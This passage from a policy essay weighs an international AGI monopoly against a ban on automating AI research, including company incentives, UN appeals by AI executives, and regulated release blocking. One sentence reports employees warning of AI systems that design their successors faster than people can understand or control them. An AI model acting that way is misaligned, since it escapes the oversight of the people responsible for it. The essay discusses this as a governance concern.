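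Such a group could still ban uses within its members' borders, as the EU does, and refuse to buy from companies that skipped its safety tests. It could not stop an American or Chinese company from automating AI research at home. It would therefore have funding and guaranteed markets but very little power to impose bans.

### What companies would gain and lose

A monopoly would divide the companies. Suppose three leading developers are each worth $1.5 trillion, and the members choose one of them to build AGI. If the other two fell to $500 billion each, the winner would have to be worth $3.5 trillion to keep the average at $1.5 trillion. A company confident of winning might support the plan, but the other two would have strong reasons to lobby against it. They could buy equity in the project, but they would still give up control of their most valuable work and get no votes.

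The winner would get public money and help with electricity and chips, but governments would decide when it could release its models, and it might not be allowed to sell to customers in countries outside the agreement.

A ban on automating AI research would leave all three companies in business. Each would lose the faster progress that automated research might bring, but so would its rivals. A company that would never stop alone for fear of falling behind might therefore accept a rule that stopped everyone. The company with the best automated research would lose the most, and all three would worry about Chinese competitors. They would also have to let inspectors see how they train their models.

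Several companies have asked for more oversight than Trump wants. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, went to the United Nations to request it (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). Amodei told the Security Council to start with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons (ChannelNews, *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale*, 2026). He also asked for ways to verify what frontier models can do and whether states keep their commitments.

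A ban on designing biological weapons would cost the companies almost nothing, because few legitimate customers want that ability. Their support for it is weak evidence that they would accept a ban on automated research, because such research could be worth a great deal to them. The best sign of support for a ban on automated research comes from their employees. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, employees of several rival companies called on Washington to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" AI development. They specifically warned about AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control them, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

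Companies might also accept regular supervision to avoid sudden orders. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. A treaty with published tests and fixed deadlines could provide such a process. Companies would benefit much less from it if the Commerce Department could still overrule an approval in an afternoon.
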